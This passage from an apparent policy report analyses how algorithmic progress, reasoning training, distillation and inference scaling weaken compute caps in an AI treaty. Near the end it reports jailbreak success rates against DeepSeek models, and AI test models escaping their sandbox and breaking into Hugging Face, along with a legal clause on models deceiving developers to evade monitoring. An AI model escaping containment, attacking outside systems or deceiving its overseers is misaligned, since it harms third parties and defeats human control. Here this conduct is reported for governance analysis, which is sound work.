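| Epoch AI | Judgment based on earlier studies | 10× | 2–50× | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | Record-setting models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2–200× around a guess of 20× | 2.5 |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the spread in the estimates is noise, because developers seldom publish their training compute and benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two. The estimates also differ because the studies measure different things.

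MIRI measures catching up to an ability that another model already has. This is easier than reaching the ability first, because a developer who follows knows it can be done, often knows roughly how to do it, and can train on the leader's output. The two studies by Ho and colleagues come closer to measuring progress at the frontier, and the 2025 study excludes distilled models where it can identify them.

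Which rate matters for a cap depends on whether a model trained before the treaty already has the dangerous ability. If one does, permitted developers can learn from it, and the catch-up rate applies. Otherwise, there is no model to distil the ability from. Epoch AI notes that a developer who has never trained above 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to make its models need less compute, but not to reach abilities beyond those of its best model. A cap agreed before the danger appears should therefore stay effective for longer than one would expect from the 16-fold and 60-fold figures.

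The estimated savings also depend on the level of ability being measured. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that an earlier estimate for image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target score was easy or hard. Early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so the savings look small. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, such as the abilities a treaty is meant to prevent, so the savings look much larger.

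Agreement between sources can mislead too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known figures between 3-fold and 4-fold a year: the 2024 estimate, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a result from *The Price of Progress* (2025). But the last concerns the cost of running models, not of training them, so it can't confirm the first.

### Improvements that help only large models

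All the rates in the table are calculated as if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. If the proportion is higher in larger runs, a cap would slow progress in methods simply by keeping runs small.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They started with a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They swapped its components for older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for improvements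 they hadn't tested raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gave a factor of about 77. At 2023 scale, even an early Transformer was 352 times more efficient than the LSTM. The other improvement that grew with scale was training on more data per parameter, which gave a factor of 3.7 in 2023. Including smaller changes, the total gain was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two improvements made up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, more slowly than chips did.

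So the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions may have come mostly from one old invention, the Transformer, which helped more as developers trained larger models. A cap would immediately stop that part of progress.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, applies this to treaties. It calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. It concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than people had thought, and that the case for also restricting research is weaker. If the cap were set a thousand times below the compute initially needed to train a dangerous model, it would last 10.8 years at the slower rate instead of 5.8.

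Even the 13-month figure may overstate the future pace, because nearly all of the gain behind it came from the switch to Transformers, which has already happened. However, Forethought's calculation starts from a total gain of 21,400-fold, far above the 3,360-fold in the current version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. The calculation also concerns runs of 10^18 FLOP. Proposed caps are around a million times higher, and developers at that level can already use most of what the Transformer offers.

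The experimental evidence is also limited. Epoch AI's review points out that the training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs less than 10^17, so the headline results extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data or post-training. Epoch AI adds that abilities improved in the year before the review while training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The older statistical studies can't settle the question, because formulas in which the value of scale changed over time fitted the 2024 study's data almost as well as the one the researchers chose, and the 2025 study had too little data to test whether that value changed.

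A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 at the treaty's cap might cut it by a factor of 100 in a much larger run. If the treaty ended or the parties raised the cap after some years, developers could benefit from several years of these larger savings at once.

### Davidson's objection

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, November 2026) argues that scale dependence matters less than this suggests. The essay is about whether automated AI research could speed itself up without more computers. Past rates of progress are one input to that forecast, and Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates them. How much it inflates them depends on how people measure progress.

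Davidson guesses that AI companies compare one year's methods with the previous year's. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The better model would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the 2025 methods, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it would train a model with the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If that is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. The correction is small because compute only tripled between the two years. Long historical comparisons, such as LSTMs with today's Transformers, are inflated far more because they span many years of growing compute.

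The part about measurement also applies to a cap. If a company reports a tenfold yearly gain measured this way, negotiators shouldn't discount it heavily, but they should discount figures from decade-long comparisons much more.

The conclusion that the effect is small applies less well to a strict treaty, because Davidson holds compute at the level of the newest models and the treaty would push it far below that. A cap of 10^24 should be tested by running both years' methods at 10^24, where methods that developers chose for runs a hundred times larger could do worse. Small corrections also add up over the life of a treaty. A thousandfold gap closes in just under six years if the gain is 3.3-fold a year, and in about seven and a half if it is 2.5-fold. The argument also depends on a guess about company practice, so Davidson asks the companies to publish the figures.

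### Whether finding better methods takes much compute

A cap might also slow the discovery of new methods, if researchers need large training runs to find them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Half could have been developed with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Both limits are far tighter than any cap near 10^24. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, although the compute needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled every year.

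In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments produces better methods. They estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, and that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks AI can do would also grow half as fast. They acknowledge that their assumption is contestable. Since the model assumes the point in dispute, it can't count as evidence for it.

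Barnett's count also has a weakness, because it gives every innovation the same weight. Gundlach and colleagues found that one change, from the LSTM to the Transformer, supplied 72 percent of the gain they could account for, so half of the innovations might represent much more or much less than half of the progress. They also point out that researchers could discard a method whose benefits grow with scale, because it may look unimpressive in a small test. Epoch AI's review cites an OpenAI researcher, Alex Paino, on the reverse problem of ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The review adds that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

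A cap would probably slow research somewhat, mainly by keeping researchers from noticing the few discoveries that pay off at scale, and much less by preventing ordinary improvements.

AI systems now do part of this work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the people who write code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. Those figures concern one product, and writing code is only one step in finding a better training method. But a cap on training runs doesn't stop companies from using their existing models for research, so g could rise during a treaty even if new models were no larger.

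Experts disagree about how far this rate could rise. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill describe some who expect several years of progress to fit into one and others who expect a bottleneck to prevent that. Epoch AI's review names training compute as a possible bottleneck. A July 2026 Epoch AI report by Phil Trammell suggests that coordination could be another, since millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results. Ho estimated a chance of about 15 percent that a year of automated research would raise efficiency 100,000-fold. A gain that size would make most compute caps too loose before the treaty's parties could meet to revise them.

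### How fast an ability spreads

Falling compute needs also let more people build a given model, and cheaper chips add to the effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which draws on work by Pilz and colleagues, gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022. If methods improve threefold a year, about 1,000 chips would be enough two years later. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023.

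Together these rates give a rough estimate of what it would cost to reach the same ability in later years. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. If methods improve threefold a year and chips keep to their trend, the ability that run produces would cost about $800,000 after three years and $40,000 after five. At Epoch AI's tenfold guess, it would cost about $21,000 after three years, and at the 1.57-fold rate from the small-scale experiment, over $5 million.

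*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for the same ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and describes the effect on a treaty. At first the parties only have to lower the threshold for the large computing centres they already monitor. Later, dangerous training fits on clusters too small to monitor. In the extreme case it fits on a single consumer graphics card, and limits on compute stop working. If every party obeys the treaty, small clusters are a problem only because the compute it permits has become enough for dangerous training. But a treaty binds states, and each state would have to control everyone in its territory who could afford such a cluster.

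If the largest developers get most of the benefit from new methods, small ones fall further behind than a general rate implies, which would make a compute cap somewhat more effective. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress for small developers has been closer to the pace of hardware. This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's finding that models trained with little compute catch up within months. The most likely explanation is that small developers borrow from large ones. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the ability of the model it learned from with about 3 percent of the training compute, according to another Epoch AI essay. Under a cap, the largest models still available to learn from would be those trained before it took effect. Small models should catch up quickly until they match those, and then progress more slowly.

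### A treaty without a precedent

All these estimates come from a period of rapid growth in compute. Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and methods improved over the same years. When two causes always rise together, researchers can't reliably estimate from statistics what one would have done without the other. The experiments avoid this problem because researchers can run old and new methods at the same scale. But they have done so only in tiny runs, using methods developed by a fast-growing industry.

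A treaty would change the behaviour that produced the data. Besides moving researchers and investors elsewhere, it might lead companies to stop publishing their methods or governments to pool them. The rates in the table don't include any of these effects.

The studies also track the compute needed to reach a given perplexity or benchmark score, and the compute needed to design a pathogen could fall faster or slower. Most of the estimates capture post-training poorly because developers publish little about it. A footnote in the Epoch AI essay that discusses DistilBERT says that if only pretraining methods were improving, governments could keep up by revising their thresholds from time to time. The essay says this probably won't be enough, because developers have found other ways to turn compute into ability.

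DeepSeek, which had to work with limited hardware, is perhaps the closest thing to a natural experiment on compute limits. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits it with methods that gave frontier performance without frontier compute, which suggests that scarcity can encourage efficiency. But DeepSeek could see what worked for its foreign competitors, who were free to build larger models the whole time. No developer would have that help under a cap that everyone obeyed.

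## Experiments on gains made after a model's main training run

The efficiency studies mostly cover pretraining. But developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run, often with little extra training compute. A model that complied with a cap when that run ended may therefore later far exceed the ability the negotiators had in mind. The best evidence on the size of these gains comes from comparisons that keep the pretrained model the same, or nearly so, and change only the later steps.

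### Expressing a gain as compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements made after training. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise a model's score as much as the technique does. If a 10^24 FLOP model with a web browser answers questions as well as a 5 × 10^24 FLOP model without one, the browser has a gain of 5 on that test.

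Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published results rather than running their own experiments. Most were more than 5, and some were more than 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
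| Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one a second model rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Running copies of a model as an agent that divides up a task | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

The gain from tool use is given as "over" 20 times the training compute because Toolformer, a tool-using model with 6.7 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute. But the two models came from different companies, so some of the difference may have had nothing to do with the tools.

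The gains are also narrow. Training a model on examples of people following instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. A gain of 20 on arithmetic therefore doesn't make a 10^24 FLOP model equivalent overall to a 2 × 10^25 FLOP model.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the techniques they describe predate models trained to reason at length. Many of the techniques are still cheap enough for people other than the original developer to use. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, much like Heim and Koessler's margin on compute thresholds, so that protective measures apply before a model reaches the level of ability that looks dangerous.

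### Training a model to reason

The best-documented recent gains come from reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a model on difficult problems to work through them at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1 in 2024, charts the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with more compute for reinforcement learning, and also with more compute for answering each problem.

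Epoch AI compared o1 with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, scores rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI guesses the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) cites a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 for reasoning models on tests like these.

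OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward r, and the training software compares that with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The software then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves occasionally.

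DeepSeek first applied this to its pretrained model without any examples of human reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and the solutions grew much longer, although nobody had programmed the model to write more. R1 itself went through further stages. The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model that DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model.

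| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 75.9 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

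DeepSeek concedes that its training data may include paraphrases of older test questions, but these can't explain most of R1's gain over V3. On AIME 2025, which was released after R1 was trained, V3 solved an average of 3.3 out of 15 problems and R1 solved 11.3.

All this took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, at a cost DeepSeek puts at $294,000. Before DeepSeek published that figure, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* had reported an estimate of about $1 million. Even that was small next to the tens of millions that leading companies often spent on pretraining. The reasoning stage's share of R1's training compute is less certain. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* equates 140,000 chip-hours on the very similar H100 with roughly 10^23 FLOP. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference paper by Caparelli Piochi, puts R1's training compute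 at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. On those numbers, the reasoning stage used about 3 percent of the total. Epoch AI had earlier put it at a fifth of pretraining.

Epoch AI concludes that each operation spent on reasoning training adds more ability than one spent on pretraining. Had OpenAI used o1's extra compute to continue pretraining GPT-4o, the scores would have barely changed. Kaplan and colleagues' power law supports this, since under it 10 percent more compute lowers pretraining loss by only about 0.5 percent. California and the EU count post-training compute, which formally closes the loophole. But they count all operations equally, so a step that can double a model's score in mathematics barely raises the total.

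Negotiators could give reasoning training more weight in the compute count, but nobody knows the right weight, and it probably falls as developers do more of this training. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), xAI reportedly used roughly 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, about as much as on pretraining, and the model did not seem to improve significantly as a result. Ord calls this evidence inconclusive, but it suggests that the first 10^23 FLOP of reasoning training improved models far more than the next 10^26 could.

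### Why the pretrained model still matters

The same experiments also give some support to capping pretraining. DeepSeek first tried its method on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves. Models with 32 billion parameters and more did improve. The exception among small models was a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for its conventionally trained version. A weak starting model can therefore still gain if its pretraining concentrated on the right subject, but it gains much less than R1 did.

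Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes post-training as a way to draw out what pretraining has put into a model. It gives the example of OLMoE, a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 after its developers improved the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. If this view is right, a cap on pretraining limits what anyone can draw out later, but a new model may still have abilities that examiners won't see for months, until somebody finds a better way to draw them out.

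The thousands of models that Zhang and colleagues examined follow this pattern. Pretrained models already score close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below them in mathematics and in following instructions. The best models with 13 billion parameters can now reach about 94 percent on hard mathematics problems but only 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, where larger models keep a clear lead. Newer models raised the top mathematics scores mainly at high levels of pretraining compute, with little sign of a general rise at lower levels.

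However, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and R1 would exceed it by a factor of 3.5. These results therefore show that R1 falls well below the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds now in law, but not that developers could reach R1's level under a strict cap.

### Distillation

A developer who can't afford reinforcement learning can copy its results. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 worked answers, most of them from a version of R1, and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME. DeepSeek also put another model of that size through more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning, and it scored only 47.0 percent. Even the smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3. It wasn't better than GPT-4o in general,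 though, and scored 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond to GPT-4o's 49.9.

Distillation adds almost nothing to a student's compute total. The answers average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. By the usual formula, this took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the teacher.

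According to Epoch AI, regulators typically count only the compute used to train a distilled model (the student), though the total also includes training the teacher model and running it to produce the student's training data. The EU does count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which can be substantial. For Microsoft's phi-4, it was about a quarter of the pretraining compute. But the EU doesn't count the training of the teacher, which largely determines what the student can learn, or of the separate models that developers train to grade answers during reinforcement learning.

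A treaty would probably struggle to count the teacher model's training compute fairly. If inspectors added all of it to every student, a tiny model that had learned from R1's answers would break a cap of 10^24. If they divided it among the students, a developer could lower the figure by making more students. A simpler rule would ban training on the output of models above the cap, but inspectors would have to know where each developer's data came from, which is much harder to check than the number of chips. Caparelli Piochi suggests that developers disclose the provenance of their models, which would help among states that comply.

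Distillation alone can't advance the frontier, and DeepSeek concludes that going further may still require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning. But if a dangerous teacher model already exists when a cap takes effect, the cap may do little good unless the parties also prevent access to that model and to any large collection of its answers.

### How more inference raises performance

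After training, a user can get better results from a model by letting it reason for longer, asking it many times, or building it into an agent. An agent combines a model with scaffolding, software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and divide a task into steps.

The arithmetic of asking many times is simple. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

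1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63 percent of the time, and at least one of 500 succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. But the user has to be able to recognise the right answer. When the user cannot check the answers, a common substitute is to take the most frequent one, which fails if the model usually makes the same mistake.

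DeepSeek's results suggest that more inference helps mainly models that have learned in training to build on their own earlier steps. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, while R1's rose from 79.8 to 86.7 percent. On 90 percent of the problems, at least one of R1's 64 answers was right. On a set of problems from 2024 competitions, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7 percent, while R1 wrote 8,793 and solved 61.8 percent. Taking a vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens than R1 did and made little difference to its accuracy. The two models have different pretraining, so this isn't a controlled test.

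These findings make it hard to separate gains from post-training from gains from inference. OpenAI measured most of o1's published scores at its highest inference setting, and R1 generates far more text than V3. Part of the apparent gain from training is therefore an ability to make good use of compute at inference, and the user pays for that compute with every answer.

### How much training compute inference can replace

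In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson, two researchers at Epoch AI, estimated that developers could cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. Ord restates this result as ten times the inference compute being worth 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute.

Ruiloba Portilla checked this against newer models in an August 2026 essay for a fellowship with MIRI's governance team. The views are the author's own. The essay groups public test results by training compute and by the number of tokens each model wrote during the whole test, then averages the ten best scores in each group. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens.

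This is about 1.16 orders of magnitude more inference, since 1.6 million tokens is about 14 times 111,300. The essay reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would mean 25 times as many tokens. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but the correct one means that replacing the same amount of training takes less extra inference than the essay reports.

The substitution may take even less compute than the increase in tokens implies, because a smaller model needs less compute for each token. If both groups had the number of parameters that gives the lowest loss for their compute, about 91 billion and 289 billion, 14 times as many tokens from the smaller models would take only about 4.5 times as much compute. This correction is rough because real models depart from those sizes.

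A bigger weakness is that the comparison doesn't vary the number of tokens given to the same model. The groups contain different models from different companies and dates. Models with 10^25 FLOP may also have had better data or post-training, so training compute may not explain all of the 14-fold difference.

The essay's second comparison is closer to an experiment. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and users can set how long each one reasons. Epoch AI estimates that their training took about 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit the smaller model and forbid the larger one. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every inference setting. On a difficult test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller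 model gained more on an easier test of customer-service tasks. In general, extra inference helped the larger model most on the harder benchmarks, where a treaty would be meant to keep the smaller model behind.

Ruiloba Portilla also finds that, in every period, the best scores stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens. This plateau has tended to move to higher token counts as newer models make use of more tokens, and scores at any given number of tokens have improved. The plateaus are weaker evidence than they appear because each point comes from a different model, so scores might fall at the high end because poor models produce needlessly long answers. The data also exclude repeated sampling with a check on the answers, which the essay lists as a subject for further study.

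Inference is also getting cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks fell by a median of 73-fold a year, although the essay's other ways of averaging gave rates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. At the median rate, a task that costs a thousand times too much today would become affordable in about 20 months. Costs would probably fall more slowly under a cap, since some of the decline came from better models that a treaty would forbid.

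### Ord's argument about thresholds

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, makes the best-known case that inference undermines compute thresholds. The argument depends on where developers use the extra inference, because inference used at deployment to answer users doesn't count as training compute. The essay's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference adds 0.7 orders of magnitude to the equivalent pretraining compute. A 10^24 FLOP model that uses 10,000 times its normal inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10^27 FLOP. Such an increase would be feasible for anyone who cared about only a few tasks. OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

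Ord has since softened his conclusion, from "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds in the original essay to complicating it in the revised version of October 2025. In both versions, he concedes that current techniques often reach plateaus that more inference cannot overcome, and that raising those plateaus takes substantial research. He adds in the revised version that models with a lot of training compute also benefit from inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most compute. This supports using a threshold as a filter more than it supports using one as a cap.

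The plateaus weaken the example of 10^24 and 10^27, because Ruiloba Portilla's data support an exchange across about one order of magnitude of training compute and the example needs three. The tenfold inference gain in the earlier example, where the cap was a thousand times below the danger level, is a more cautious guess. If other post-training techniques added a further factor of 10, the two gains together would shorten the time that cap lasts from about six years to two, assuming efficiency triples each year. This probably overstates the loss, because the gains measured for reasoning models already include their longer answers, and some estimates of yearly efficiency include post-training.

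Developers can also use inference during training by running a model at great length, keeping its best solutions, and training the next model on them. Ord argues that this need not defeat a threshold, because the EU's definition counts such compute towards the total. The inference would put the new model over the threshold, although the European duties apply only once the developer puts the model on the market. A treaty that capped training itself would apply without that delay.

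But the developer could repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. The program searched ahead from each position, using its estimates of which moves were good, and was then trained to bring those estimates closer to the search results. After 40 days and 29 million games, its rating with search was 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Even without search, it played at a professional level. Ord thinks language models might improve through a similar loop but stresses that it may stall early. He wrote in October 2025 that no company was yet known to have made it work for language models.

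Ruiloba Portilla considers this loop a more serious threat to a cap than inference at deployment, though the evidence is circumstantial. Developers are building models that are smaller relative to their training compute and cheaper to run, as they would need to be to generate large amounts of training data. Whether a cap limits the loop depends on how the treaty counts compute. Suppose a developer trains ten models in succession, each on the best output of the last, and uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP each time. Every model complies with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, yet training the whole series takes 9 × 10^24. To apply the cap to that total, the parties would have to include the compute used to train all of a model's predecessors, as they would with distillation.

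Caparelli Piochi's paper extends the argument to current law. It identifies three gaps: models below a threshold can match those above it by using more inference, tests at one inference budget don't measure what a model can do at a higher one, and auditors often can't see a model's reasoning or rely on what they do see. The paper reports no new measurements, and its main example is weaker than it suggests. R1 matched o1 in mathematics with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but it scored 71.5 on GPQA Diamond to o1's 75.7, and much of its success came from reinforcement learning, which counts as training.

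*The Inference Gap* is more useful on testing. If examiners clear a model after testing it with short answers, they still know little about what it can do with a thousand times as many tokens. The paper therefore proposes that developers declare the largest inference budget they will offer and that examiners test at that level. This works for models that a company runs on its own computers, but no declaration can limit how long people run a model they have downloaded.

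### Counting the chips that run a model

Heavy inference needs hardware, which a treaty could also limit. How much protection this gives depends on how many tasks someone wants to do. If a user gave a 91-billion-parameter model, trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 times the inference of an ordinary 1,000-token answer, it would generate 10 million tokens, using about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. A single A100 could do this in about an hour and a half at its rated speed. Chips generate text far more slowly than their rating implies, but even if the work took 20 times as long, a handful of A100s could finish it in a day.

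A million such tasks would need about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1,000 A100s running at full speed for nearly ten weeks. Inspectors who count chips have a fair chance of finding an installation of that size. A limit on chips can therefore restrict large-scale automated hacking, or many copies of a model working at once, but it does almost nothing to stop someone who needs a single answer. An appendix to Forethought's version of Ord's essay makes a similar point about cost. For one question, a developer could generate trillions of tokens, as many as the model was trained on, before it noticeably affected the total budget.

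According to Caparelli Piochi's paper, the inference behind agents can far exceed a model's training budget. It can when added up across all of a model's users, but a single task with 500 calls to R1, each of 30,000 tokens, takes about a three-millionth of R1's training compute. Ord adds that inference doesn't need one large data centre, as training usually does. Operators can spread it over many smaller sites, where it is harder to monitor.

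### From benchmark scores to dangerous abilities

Nearly all of these measurements come from mathematics, programming and examination questions, because researchers can check the answers automatically. The training methods also favour such tasks. DeepSeek reports that its approach depends on a reliable reward, and that its ways of judging answers generalise poorly to open-ended work. The large gains are therefore most informative about dangers that involve tasks whose results can also be checked automatically.

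Someone trying to break into a computer can run an exploit against a copy of the target and see at once whether it works, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may be good enough. The same check can serve as a reward in training. With a pathogen, each check takes weeks of skilled laboratory work, so nobody can run through 500 attempts overnight. That work also depends on specialised knowledge, and R1 gained only five points over V3 on obscure facts. Post-training and inference therefore probably weaken a compute cap more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

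Even within programming, the gains were uneven. R1 improved greatly on contest problems, but its score for repairing real software rose only from 42.0 to 49.2 percent. DeepSeek attributes this to having trained it very little on such work. A model may therefore score low on a task only because nobody has yet trained it for that task. The developers in these studies weren't trying to produce dangerous abilities, but someone who wanted them could fine-tune a model for them or connect it to the right equipment. Davidson and colleagues report that researchers had already connected a model to robots that synthesise chemicals.

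Benchmark scores also don't measure how a model behaves. When DeepSeek's testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4 percent of the time and R1 85.9 percent. DeepSeek's own service blocks most of these answers with a separate filter, but someone who downloads the model can run it without one. V3 and R1 share a pretraining run, so a limit on pretraining compute would not distinguish between them.

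## Real systems that caused concern below the legal limits

Benchmark scores show that models below a legal compute threshold can be very capable, but not whether such models have caused real trouble. Much of the evidence on that dates from 2026. The best-known case is a break-in by two OpenAI models that California's SB 53 did not cover, though the reason they weren't covered may have had little to do with compute.

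### The Hugging Face break-in

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from outside computers. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets shared by developers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had earlier carried out a months-long breakout, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. By November, the Governor of California was referring to dozens of recent incidents in which models had left test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

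OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state considered the incident to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. The models may have used less than 10^26 FLOP, or the harm may have been too small. Only the first would be a failure of compute as a proxy, because if the harm was too small, the law would have missed the same break-in by a model ten times larger.

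SB 53 requires developers to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

| Kind of incident | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured | The models broke into another company, and nobody reported an injury |
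| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | The harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

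The break-in does not meet the first three definitions, whatever the models' training compute. The fourth does not require injury, so it is the only one for which compute could have made a difference. To apply it, the state would also have had to find that the models deceived OpenAI, which requires more than escaping from a sandbox, and that the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour. All four definitions concern frontier models, so none of them applied if neither model exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

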